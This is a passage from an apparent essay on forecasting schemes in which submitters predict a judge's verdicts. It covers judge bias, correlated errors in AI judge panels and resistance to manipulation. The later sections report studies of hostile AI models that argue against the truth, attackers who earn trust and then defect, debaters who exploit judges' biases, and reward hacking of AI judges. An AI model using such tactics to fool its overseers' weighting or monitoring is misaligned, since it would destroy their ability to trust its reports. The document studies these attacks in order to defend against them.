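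She should report 56.5%. That report has an expected Brier score of 0.246 against the verdict, compared with 0.316 for her real belief of 30%. Its expected score against the truth is 0.28, which is worse than the 0.21 her real belief would get and the 0.25 she would get by saying 50% about everything.

More submitters don't help. Averaging removes their separate random errors, but the 26.5 points that come from the judge stay the same.

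Random checks won't reveal the problem either, because they compare the submitters' estimates with the judge's answers, which nobody checks against the facts. The judge says yes to 56.5% of the claims like this one, so the submitters look perfectly calibrated. The tram panel is better off because its estimates can eventually be checked against whether the tram ran.

With an error this simple, a more likely claim still gets a higher prediction, so a foundation that only wanted to rank its claims would lose little. But a judge's errors probably depend on the kind of claim. Suppose half of the false claims come with impressive footnotes, and the judge accepts 70% of those and 10% of the others. She still accepts 40% of false claims overall, and 95% of true ones. But a claim with footnotes that is 30% likely to be true now gets a higher prediction (77.5%) than a claim without footnotes that is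 60% likely to be true (61%).

### When submitters share the judge's bias

The submitter in this example knows better than the judge, but submitters can also make the judge's mistake without noticing. A commenter on the 2019 experiment pointed out that Van Nostrand's verdicts were only a stand-in for the truth, and that her errors might lean in one direction rather than be purely random. The mailing-list forecasters came from similar circles, so they might lean the same way. The commenter's hypothetical example was a shared tendency to disagree with conventional wisdom.

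If that happened, the forecasters would have matched her verdicts partly because they were similar to her, and some of their lead over the crowdworkers would not reflect skill. The crowdworkers also had a separate disadvantage, which was that they didn't know who the judge was. The commenter guessed that shared bias explained only a small part of the result.

The reply largely accepted the point. It said the project was meant to show only that the method can help people deliberate, not that it gets much closer to the truth, though it might still get closer than most other methods. A whole society can share a mistake, and such mistakes are hard to escape. In ancient Egypt, for example, someone would have had to think intensely to see that the popular religion was false, and would also have needed permission to say so.

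That is a fair answer for an exploratory project, but a foundation that pays for answers needs to know how large the shared bias is. The 2019 data can't show this, because there is no independent answer key for claims about pre-industrial law. Shared bias is also harder to fix than a bias the submitters can see. If submitters know the judge is wrong, the organiser can ask them for a better answer, but submitters who share the judge's mistake don't have one to give.

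### Too little weight on other people's estimates

Judges who read submissions, like the tram panel, can also err by learning too little from them. Psychologists study this with an experiment called the judge-advisor system. A person makes a numerical estimate, sees someone else's, and may then revise. The "weight of advice" is the share of the distance they move:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

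A judge who starts at 30%, sees advice of 60% and ends at 42% has given the advice a weight of 0.4. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. The average was 0.32 when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. The true averages may be somewhat lower, because the pattern of results suggests that some studies with low weights went unpublished. The usual scoring also counts a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average slightly.

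The usual benchmark for the weight a judge gives an adviser's estimate is 0.5, which is right when the two are equally good and make independent errors. With a single adviser, giving somewhat less weight adds little error. If each person's estimate has an expected squared error of 1, an equal average of the two has an error of 0.50, and an average that gives the adviser 39% of the weight has an error of 0.52.

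With ten such advisers the loss is much larger. The judge does best by giving their average a weight of ten-elevenths, or 91%, which reduces her squared error to 0.09. If she moves only 39% of the way towards it, her squared error is 0.39, more than four times as large. The gap is smaller when the advisers' errors overlap. If those errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another but none with hers, her lowest possible squared error is 0.35, and a weight of 39% gives her 0.46. Bailey and colleagues found no sign that people give several pieces of advice more weight than one, but fewer than 6% of the studies tested this.

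A judge who has researched a question for days should often give the crowd less than half the weight, so a low weight isn't always a mistake. To show that people give advice too little weight, an experimenter has to know how accurate both the judge and the advice are.

Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, did this with a task in which people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Each participant worked with seven artificial advisers, whose accuracy and confidence the researchers set relative to the participant's own. In the second of two experiments, the researchers also told the 43 participants their own accuracy and that of each adviser. The advisers were on average exactly as accurate as the participants, but the participants still gave the advice a weight of only 0.35.

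The advice raised accuracy from 43% to 53%. But participants gained least, compared with what was possible, from the best advisers. With an adviser about 20 points more accurate than themselves, they improved by 17 points but still finished 4 points below the adviser, so they would have done better by copying the adviser's answers. Using all the information in the best way would have added another 10 points. Telling people about everyone's accuracy made no significant difference to how well they used advice overall. So an organiser can't assume that showing judges each submitter's record will be enough to make them use the estimates well.

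Several explanations fit these results. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes the low weight to people's confidence in their first answer combined with little trust in the advice. Judges may also discount advice because they know their own reasons and not the adviser's. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* notes that people consistently favour their own view when the new information is somebody else's opinion. When they revise a probability after seeing other kinds of information, they sometimes cling to their starting point and sometimes neglect it, with no consistent bias. This is another reason to show judges the submitters' facts before their numbers.

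A panel may underweight advice more than a single judge does. Pairs who judged together gave advice less weight than individuals did, because working as a pair made them more confident. It is safer for each judge to revise their forecast alone before the panel meets.

### Anchoring on a number

*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes another cause of low weights, called anchoring. People stay too close to their first estimate, so they think less about the advice and adjust too little. People can also anchor on a number that isn't their own. In an experiment published in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel in front of people and then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

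The participants in the dots experiment also gave too much weight to the stated confidence of advisers who reported high confidence whether or not they were accurate. Participants partly corrected for this, but much less than they should have, even after the researchers told them about it.

In the foundation's scheme, anchoring makes the random checks understate the submitters' errors. Suppose a judge working alone would give 30%. If she first sees the submitters' average of 60% and moves 39% of the way towards it, she gives about 42%. The submitters were 30 points away from her independent view, but the measured error is only 18 points. The organiser therefore pays them too much and expects the unchecked predictions to be better than they are.

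The foundation can keep a judge from anchoring on the average by hiding it until she has entered her verdict, as in the 2019 experiment. The tram panel has a harder choice, since a judge who writes down a prior first may anchor on that instead. One solution is for each judge to give an estimate based on the evidence alone, which the organiser then combines with the submitters' average by a formula, using the weight that worked best on past questions. A judge who wants to depart from the result would have to give a reason.

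### Four months of argument

If judges discount advice because they can't see the reasons for it, long discussion should help. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast threats to humanity, including the risk of extinction.

Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and specialists then discussed the questions in separate groups and could revise their forecasts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists for another round of debate and revision. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence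 of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

The specialists began more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-run threat from AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's forecasts. In a related project, 22 specialists and generalist forecasters worked together to find the questions that divided them most. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

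Karger and colleagues think the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing clues about the distant future. They think it makes more sense if people were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions whose results couldn't embarrass them soon. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones.

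Keeping an estimate unchanged isn't always an error. Both sides may have already known the main arguments, in which case hearing them again should change little. But each side also learned that a group of capable people had considered the same arguments and disagreed, which is a reason to update unless one's own group is clearly the better judge.

The first results suggest that superforecasters and specialists could each have learned something from the other. By mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports nearly identical accuracy for superforecasters and for specialists answering questions in their own field. The superforecasters did worse on AI, where they had given the actual outcomes on four measures of progress an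 average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the specialists. The specialists did worse on some green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50.

The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, and this gain didn't require anyone to change their mind. The median still did not beat simply extrapolating existing trends.

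Accuracy on these 38 questions barely correlated with people's views about long-run risks, so an organiser can't use the early results to decide which camp should judge questions about 2100. More questions resolve in 2030, which may help.

The tournament is only a partial guide to the tram panel. Its participants argued as equals with people who disagreed with them, often about events decades away. The tram judges had a question about the next twelve months and could look up a decisive fact, so they would probably change their estimates more. The tournament's result is a stronger warning for a panel that judges distant or unverifiable questions.

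### Why more judges may not help

An organiser who doubts one judge may appoint several. Suppose three judges each accept 95% of true claims and 40% of false ones, their errors are independent, and the majority decides. The panel then accepts 99% of true claims and 35% of false ones. The submitter who thinks a claim is 30% likely to be true should report 54.4% instead of 56.5%, which is a small improvement. A very large panel of this kind would reject nearly every false claim.

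But if all three judges are impressed by footnotes, adding judges means accepting more of the false claims that have them. Each judge accepts 70% of these claims, and the majority accepts 78%. A larger panel would accept almost all of them.

The formula from the previous section for counting overlapping submitters applies to judges too. K judges whose errors have correlation r count as K/(1 + (K − 1)r) independent ones. If each judge's random error has a standard deviation of 15 points and the correlation is 0.5, three judges together have a random error of 12.2 points, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 10.6. Any bias the judges share adds to this error.

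Several researchers measured this in 2026 with panels of AI models. The most quoted finding, from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), is that nine AI judges amount to about two independent votes. The finding also appears in other papers, including *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (Lago, Castellana and Nemše, 2026). Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes.

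The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. If the models had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the majority would have been right on about 94%. On two other sets of sentences, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

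Some of those "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most people read differently. That can't explain the whole result, because the nine models still counted as only 2.67 judges on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also no longer current.

Newer models' errors seem to overlap at least as much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two answers. Ten judges built from five small models counted as about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were far more accurate, but they made the same mistakes so often that they counted as 1.41. The table compares Kohli's panel with three panels from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim.

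| Panel | Correlation of errors | Judges count as | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, sentence pairs (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |
| Five small models, answer pairs (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three leading models, same answer pairs | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Eleven models, small and leading, same answer pairs | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

A panel with a higher effective number of judges isn't necessarily better. Adding small models to three leading ones made the errors more varied, but the three leading models alone were still more accurate. On a second set, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. The effective number of judges mainly shows how much confidence to place in agreement. If three leading models all answer yes, the organiser has a little more evidence than one of them would give.

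*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models on the easier task of judging whether a solution was correct when given the right answer. It tried all ten possible panels of three drawn from the five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, a gain of 0.06 points. The standard error is about 0.12 points, so the gain is indistinguishable from zero even for the best of the ten panels.

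Debate between the judges lowered accuracy in every version Laddha and colleagues tried, although discussion between different models had helped in the football and disc-counting studies. The difference may arise because a yes-or-no verdict gives the models little to exchange, so a confident mistake can spread to a judge that had been right.

These panels all classified text rather than forecasting events. Human judges' errors may also overlap less. Kohli estimates that ten people count as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the same sentences, but the estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable. Three colleagues who have worked together for years could be much more alike.

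### Asking submitters for two numbers

The organiser could ask each submitter to predict the judge's verdict and to state their own belief. The submitter in the first example would then report 56.5% and 30%. From a gap that large, the organiser can tell that the submitter expects the judge to be wrong, and the judge can read her reasons before deciding.

Paying for the belief is harder, because most claims have no known answer to score it against. The organiser can hide some claims with known answers among the rest and score beliefs on those. As long as submitters can't recognise these claims, they have a reason to state their real belief every time. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues similarly propose scoring forecasters' predictions of other people's judgments in addition to scoring accuracy.

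In the tournament, the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. Submitters who make that mistake will predict verdicts close to their own beliefs, so the gap between the two will understate their disagreement with the judge. If submitters share the judge's bias, there will be no gap.

The organiser can detect a shared bias by also giving the judge claims with known answers. If she accepts 40% of false claims and 95% of true ones, the organiser can convert a predicted verdict v back into a belief by calculating (v − 0.40)/0.55, which turns 56.5% into 30%. The correction needs many test claims. If she accepts twenty of fifty false ones, her true rate could easily be 33% or 47%, and the corrected belief would then be 38% or 20%. The correction also assumes that she judges the real claims as reliably as the test claims, but she may be less reliable when the answer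 isn't yet known.

Asking judges for comparisons instead of ratings can remove some biases without any testing. If a judge overrates every organisation's achievements by half, predictions of her ratings will be too high, but her view that one organisation achieved twice as much as another is unaffected. Comparisons don't remove the bias if she favours one of the two.

### Choosing and checking the judges

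Judges from different camps should have different biases, and the tournament's results on AI and hydrogen suggest that they sometimes do. But the judges may never agree, and then the result depends on which ones the organiser chooses. If worried judges estimate 20% and sceptics estimate 0.12%, the mean is 13% with two worried judges and one sceptic, and 7% with one worried judge and two sceptics. With equal numbers of each, the mean is 10%, but averaging the log-odds gives 1.7%. On a question like this, publishing both camps' estimates would be more honest than publishing an average.

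Judges from different organisations can also share errors. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven developers, the panel's effective number of judges fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. An organiser should therefore choose judges by comparing their mistakes on questions with known answers, since a different employer or profession may do little to make their errors differ.

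The organiser can also check a judge against her own later view. Along with her verdict, the judge predicts what it would be after ten more hours of work, or a year later. The organiser then picks some questions at random for her to study again, and uses a proper scoring rule to score her prediction against her new verdict. This would penalise a judge who stops too early or claims too much certainty. Van Nostrand's consistency checks were a small step in this direction.

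A judge who is misled by footnotes in the same way every year will still predict her later view perfectly, so paying her for accurate predictions doesn't correct the error. She also controls that later view, so the payment gives her a reason to stick to her first answer. The organiser can remove this incentive by giving the second review to someone who hasn't seen the first verdict, but that won't correct an error both people share.

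For the same reason, a judge has to do some research of her own, although Gooen argues in *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* that she may need little. A judge who reads only what the submitters read can't discover that their main source is wrong. She should research a few questions from scratch, even if she bases most of her verdicts on the submitters' evidence.

Publishing reasons could help in both directions. Judges seem to discount other people's estimates partly because they can't see the reasons behind them, and submitters could supply those reasons. The tournament shows that this may not be enough, at least when nobody can check the arguments. Writing out reasons doesn't make AI judges more independent. When Kohli asked the nine models to reason step by step, the correlation of their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46.

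Publishing a judge's reasons lets outsiders find mistakes, but it also makes the judge easier to predict. A submitter who learns from published verdicts that the judge trusts footnotes will raise her prediction for the footnoted claim from 56.5% to 77.5%. This moves the predictions closer to the verdicts but further from the truth. To benefit from publication, the organiser needs a way to correct the judge. For example, the organiser could pay anyone who shows with checkable evidence that a verdict was wrong, and let a second panel rule on the challenge.

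*JuryProbe* (2026) takes a similar approach with AI judges. It estimates when a panel's approval of a factual claim is likely to reflect a shared mistake, and sends those claims to be checked against evidence instead of asking more judges to vote. A foundation could do the same when its judges accept a kind of claim they have been wrong about before.

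## What noisy and hostile submissions do to the result

A scheme that anyone can enter will attract careless submitters and some who want a particular answer. A company that owns land beside the tram line may want the panel to forecast an early opening. In the foundation's scheme, an organisation whose claims are under review could predict that the judges will accept them all. The harm depends partly on how the organiser combines the submissions, because a method that works well with careless submitters may do badly against organised ones.

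### Noise, shared mistakes and manipulators

Suppose the honest tram submissions follow a bell curve around 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the errors are independent, averaging two hundred submissions reduces the noise to a standard error of about one point. The median's standard error is about 25% larger. Noise hardly affects a judge who reads the reasons, since careless submitters seldom give good ones.

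Neither averaging nor taking the median removes a mistake that most submitters share, but a judge who traces the reasons to their source can catch it. AI submitters are especially prone to shared mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that when several copies of a Qwen3 model judged the same answers, their errors had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. At a correlation of 0.95, ten copies count as 1.05 independent judges.

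A lone manipulator has little effect on a large crowd. One person in two hundred who says 99% moves the mean by a quarter of a point and the median by even less. In a group of five, the same person moves the mean by ten points. Averaging log-odds is riskier, because a single submission of exactly 0% or 100% is infinite on that scale and decides the result alone. An organiser who averages log-odds should limit submissions to a range such as 1% to 99%.

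Accidental errors can look like manipulation. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studied panels of AI models that rate answers. When a model's output was malformed, the program reading it recorded a zero. This happened with up to 33% of the smallest model's ratings on one set of multilingual questions. If nine AI forecasters estimate 60% and a program records the tenth as 0%, the mean falls to 54% but the median stays at 60%.

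Acharya and his co-authors prove that if even a small share of ratings can be arbitrarily wrong, the mean's error has no upper limit, however large the panel. They recommend the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the ratings. For a single number, this is the ordinary median. The geometric median's error stays bounded as long as fewer than half of the ratings are bad. In their tests, the mean was still better when the errors were pure noise.

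A coordinated group does more damage than a lone manipulator, and taking the median only partly limits that damage. The table assumes two hundred tram submissions, with the honest ones spread around 50% as before and the hostile ones all at 99%.

| Hostile submitters out of 200 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 60% | 55% |
| 80 | 70% | 65% |
| 90 | 72% | 70% |
| 101 | 75% | 99% |

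The median is better than the mean until there are about 93 attackers, a little under half of the submissions. Beyond that it is worse, and once the attackers are a majority it equals their answer. Forty attackers could also submit 65% instead of 99%. The median would still be 55%, and the attack would be much harder to spot.

Another option is to limit the influence of the most extreme reports, as a truncated mean does. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) proves that a truncated mean is the best rule in one simple model where the penalty is the absolute error. It also finds that when the experts' information and reports can take more varied forms, even the best rule is vulnerable to hostile experts.

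A judge who reads arguments has the opposite weakness. One person with a convincing lie might move her, even though forty people who say 99% without giving reasons shouldn't. A single comment from the former rail regulator moved the tram panel from 65% to 20%, and a forged comment about a certificate could do the same. The panel was safe only because it checked the public register. A coordinated group can also make a lie look better supported by having several accounts cite different invented documents that "confirm" it. Judges should therefore count the sources they have verified and ignore how many people cite them.

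### Why a hostile majority wins without outside information

Suppose 120 submitters say the tram has an 80% chance of opening and 80 submitters say 20%. The 80 might be honest, while the other 120 copy what honest people would say if the line were nearly ready. Or the 120 might be honest, while the 80 copy what honest people would say if the line were far behind. Any formula gives the same answer in both cases because the two hundred numbers are the same, and that answer is badly wrong in at least one of them. Trusting the majority works only if the organiser already knows, from information outside the submissions, that most submitters are honest.

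If hostile submitters can write arguments as plausible as the honest ones, written arguments solve the problem only when they point to a fact that the judges can look up. The tram panel could receive 199 dishonest submissions and still get the right answer from the former regulator, as long as it read her comment and opened the register.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) describes two ways to handle data that may be mostly bad. One is to give a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. If at least 40 of the two hundred tram submitters are honest and roughly agree, there can be at most five separate groups of that size, so the list needs at most five answers. The other is to use a small amount of trusted data to decide which answer is right. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) explains that a program can combine the two by first producing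 the list and then using a few trusted data points to choose from it, but the result is only as accurate as the best answer on the list. The tram panel could do something similar by taking the best argument from each large group and researching only the points on which they disagree.

The foundation's random checks give it trusted data. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, studied a manager who asks many workers to rate many items, when an unknown share of the workers are reliable and the rest may be colluding against her. She wants to select nearly all of the good items while letting in only a small share of bad ones. They proved that she can do this by checking a number of items that doesn't increase when the crowd grows or the share of reliable workers falls. But if the reliable share halves, each worker has to rate about eight times as many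 items. Halving the permitted share of bad items requires about four times as many checks by the manager and sixteen times as many ratings from each worker.

These results are encouraging for the foundation because they suggest that a hostile majority doesn't have to overwhelm a few honest judges. But the formulas describe only how the work grows and leave out constant factors, so they don't establish whether twenty-five checks are enough.

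### Weighting submitters by their record

The simplest use of the random checks is to give each submitter a weight based on how often they have been right. Suppose a submitter is right 70% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. If the answer is yes, they say yes with a probability of 0.7, and if it is no, they say yes with a probability of 0.3. Their "yes" therefore multiplies the odds of yes by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. For someone who is right with probability r, the multiplier is r/(1 − r). Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds, so the submitter's weight is

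weight = log(r/(1 − r))

Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. Someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their "no" counts as evidence for yes.

Suppose one submitter with a 70% record says yes, and two submitters who have each been right 20% of the time say no. A majority vote gives no. The first submitter's answer adds ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 to the log-odds of yes. The other two each have a weight of ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, so each no adds 1.39 to the log-odds of yes. If yes and no were equally likely at the start, the total is 3.62, which is a probability of about 97% for yes.

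The calculation assumes the three submitters make independent errors. If the two unreliable submitters always agree on their answer beforehand, the organiser should count their two answers as one, which lowers the probability of yes to 90%.

A record of 20% can also be misleading. If the judges accept only a fifth of the claims, a submitter who says yes to everything without reading it will be right 20% of the time. Those answers carry no information, so it would be a mistake to treat each "yes" as evidence for no. The organiser can avoid this by keeping two records for each submitter, one for claims where the right answer was yes and one for claims where it was no. This submitter says yes equally often in both cases, so the correct weight is zero.

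### Three AI models, one or two of them hostile

In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) tested this kind of weighting on panels of three AI models. The panels judged whether claims were true. They were given 500 claims from each of three datasets: one of medical claims, one of claims that take several steps of reasoning, and one built around common misconceptions. Each claim was run three times, for a total of 4,500 trials. In each trial, every model gave an opening answer with its reasons. Then, for two rounds, the models could propose an answer, challenge another model's answer or concede.

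In the attacks, one or two of the three models had instructions to argue against the truth. These hostile models knew the correct answer, chose the wrong answer that was easiest to defend, supported each other and tried to blend in. On these claims, a hostile model's opening answer was wrong about 90% of the time. The table shows how often each way of combining the answers was right.

| Method | No attacker | One hostile model | Two hostile models |
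|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 57.3% | 36.9% |
| A further model reads the arguments and combines them | 71.8% | 56.1% | 48.3% |
| Vote that excludes models with a record no better than chance | 72.6% | 75.1% | 66.1% |
| One reliability weight for each model | 75.1% | 79.4% | 73.4% |
| Separate records for yes and no | 75.8% | 81.2% | 89.2% |
| Reliability estimated from agreement alone | 65.9% | 66.4% | 17.8% |

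The model that read the arguments was stronger than any of the three panel models, but with two attackers it did slightly worse than a coin flip. It had to judge each argument afresh, and the attackers' arguments were good. The weighting methods ignored the text and used only which answer each model had supported and its past record.

The last row shows the hostile-majority problem in practice. This method had no correct answers to learn from, so it estimated each model's reliability from how often the models agreed. With two attackers, it rated the attackers as the reliable models. Reversing every answer it gave would have made it right about 82% of the time, but there was no way to tell from the models' answers that they needed reversing.

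The weighting methods learned the models' records from about 25 questions with known answers, and in tests without attackers, using more questions improved accuracy little. Twenty-five questions are plausibly enough to tell allies from enemies, since a record of 20% or 70% then has a standard error of eight or nine points. That is small enough to distinguish those two records, but not 65% from 75%. The foundation also checks 25 claims, but a submitter who answered only 40 of the 500 would have a record based on about two checked claims.

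The rise in accuracy from 75.8% without an attack to 89.2% under one depends on the attackers knowing the right answer and almost always opposing it. Their answers are then very informative, because the organiser can reverse them once the attackers have been identified. A real lobbyist who wants a forecast of an early opening doesn't know the truth and will sometimes be right by accident, so reversing that person's answers would improve accuracy much less.

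Discussion made the honest models less reliable. With one attacker, an honest model switched to the attacker's answer 10.9% of the time. With two, the reliability of the one remaining honest model fell to about 55%. Using only the opening answers would have raised accuracy from about 74% to 93% with the simple weights, and from 89.2% to 93.6% with the separate records. Even without attackers, discussion helped little on these claims. Under one set of weights, it corrected 185 of the 4,500 decisions and turned 168 from right to wrong.

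This is an exception to the earlier finding that AI models gain from talking before they forecast, which came from a study where everyone was honest. An organiser who can't rule out attackers should collect everyone's answers before any discussion and base the formula on those.

Stan and Napoletano also tried multiple-choice questions. With two attackers, separate records scored 84.0% on medical research questions, compared with 20.9% for a majority vote. On a general-knowledge test, separate records scored 72.1%, slightly below the 74.3% scored by a related statistical method that learned from the same labelled questions. The panel consisted of small models already well behind the best ones when the study appeared, and the model that combined the arguments was also small. A current model might be more resistant to bad arguments, but it would also face attackers that argue better.

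### How an attacker can defeat the weights

An attacker can behave well until the organiser trusts them. When the two hostile models answered honestly on all the labelled questions and turned hostile afterwards, simple weights scored 17%, less than half the score of a majority vote, because the method gave those two models the most weight based on their earlier answers. Accuracy was 45% when the attackers turned hostile for the last fifth of the labelled questions, and 56% when they did so for the last three-tenths. The foundation should keep updating its records, and it could limit how much weight anyone can earn.

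Attackers can also take turns. In a simulation with three models, a different pair was hostile on each question, so no model built up a bad record of its own. When the attack changed 40% of the hostile models' answers, none of the weighting methods beat a majority vote, which scored about 56%. On an open website, an attacker could do the same by opening a new account after each attack. Requiring people to build a record before their estimates count makes this harder.

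Attackers who are always wrong do poorly against these weights. In another simulation, with the same two models hostile throughout, simple weights were 75% accurate without an attack, 68% when the attackers gave wrong answers 40% of the time, and 92% when they were always wrong. An attacker who is right on most questions and lies on the few that matter will be much harder to detect.

Negative weights create a further risk. In the earlier example, suppose the right answer is yes and the two submitters who have been right 20% of the time know that the organiser reverses their answers. If they truthfully say yes, the rule gives yes a probability of only 13%. Setting negative weights to zero prevents this. It loses some accuracy when attackers haven't noticed the reversal, just as the vote that excluded unreliable models lost some accuracy, but it seems the safer choice for an open scheme.

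Another problem for the foundation is that its records measure agreement with the judges. If the judges are wrong about a certain kind of claim, the weights will penalise the submitters who are right about it.

### A judge who hears interested arguers

The model that read the arguments did badly, but researchers have also tested more careful ways of presenting arguments to a judge. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and the judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare this with a single adviser arguing for one answer, which may be wrong. The advisers are usually AI models that know more than the judge.

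In the main studies of 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues found smaller and less consistent benefits when the judge had all the information. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that when such studies compared debate with a single adviser, the adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time. It adds that in an earlier study with people, many of the judges' errors happened because the adviser hid the relevant evidence.

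Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people's judgments about little-known scientific and technical developments. Participants chose between two statements, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that argued for one side. By design, about half started with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy among those who questioned a single copy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

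The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above a coin flip. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 90 people for debate and 80 for the single adviser, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could be chance. Confident judgments were more accurate. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61% of all judgments after the debate were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, but combining people's votes after they had read it raised accuracy to 62.5%, or 65.3% with more weight for confident voters.

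AI judges gained less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. A single adviser significantly lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. When three copies of that model discussed a debate, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it just 18% of the time. In groups of different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones.

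Debaters can also win by exploiting the judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates about stories, and one side in each debate used an argument built on a common bias. Of the 188 judges who didn't decide by looking for inconsistencies, 119 chose that side. Only two of the eight who did chose it, though eight people are too few to prove much. Even among the thirteen judges who mentioned a bias, eight sided with the debater who used it.

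Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps. One AI model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct, either from the defence alone or after a critic had also agreed or disagreed. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five combinations of models tested and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, and most of the gain came from rejecting wrong ones.

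In the three successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had written. One of these judges had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but it is sensible for the tram panel's judge to treat objections as claims to look up, because they can do harm if they replace her own checking.

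The critic's first comment provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. On programming problems, a second adviser defending its own answer didn't help either. So for each argument that would change the panel's estimate a lot, the organiser could ask one capable person to look for flaws, which takes far less work than a full debate.

Less adversarial formats may suit weaker judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3%, but two stronger judges did about 3% to 4% worse. Any cooperative format can fail when both advisers favor the same wrong answer, because they then have no disagreement to work through.

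As Gooen warned, submitters who take part for months may learn which arguments persuade the judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied a similar problem in AI training, where a model rewarded by an AI judge can learn to please the judge without being right. The model's accuracy eventually collapsed when it trained without an opponent, but the judge stayed accurate for much longer when the model trained by debating. However, Carro and her co-authors mention another 2026 experiment in which debaters learned to exploit the judge. A regular critic probably slows this kind of learning, but judges should still check some of the facts themselves.

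### Judges who each see one step

Another defence is to show each judge only part of the argument. Ought (2020) tried this with short arguments about film reviews. Each argument was a small tree, with a main claim at the top, supporting claims below it, and quotations from the review at the bottom. Each participant saw only one step, such as the main claim and the supporting claims directly beneath it, and did not see the review. They estimated how likely the claim was to be true if the claims or quotations supporting it were true. The organisers then combined these estimates to judge the whole argument.

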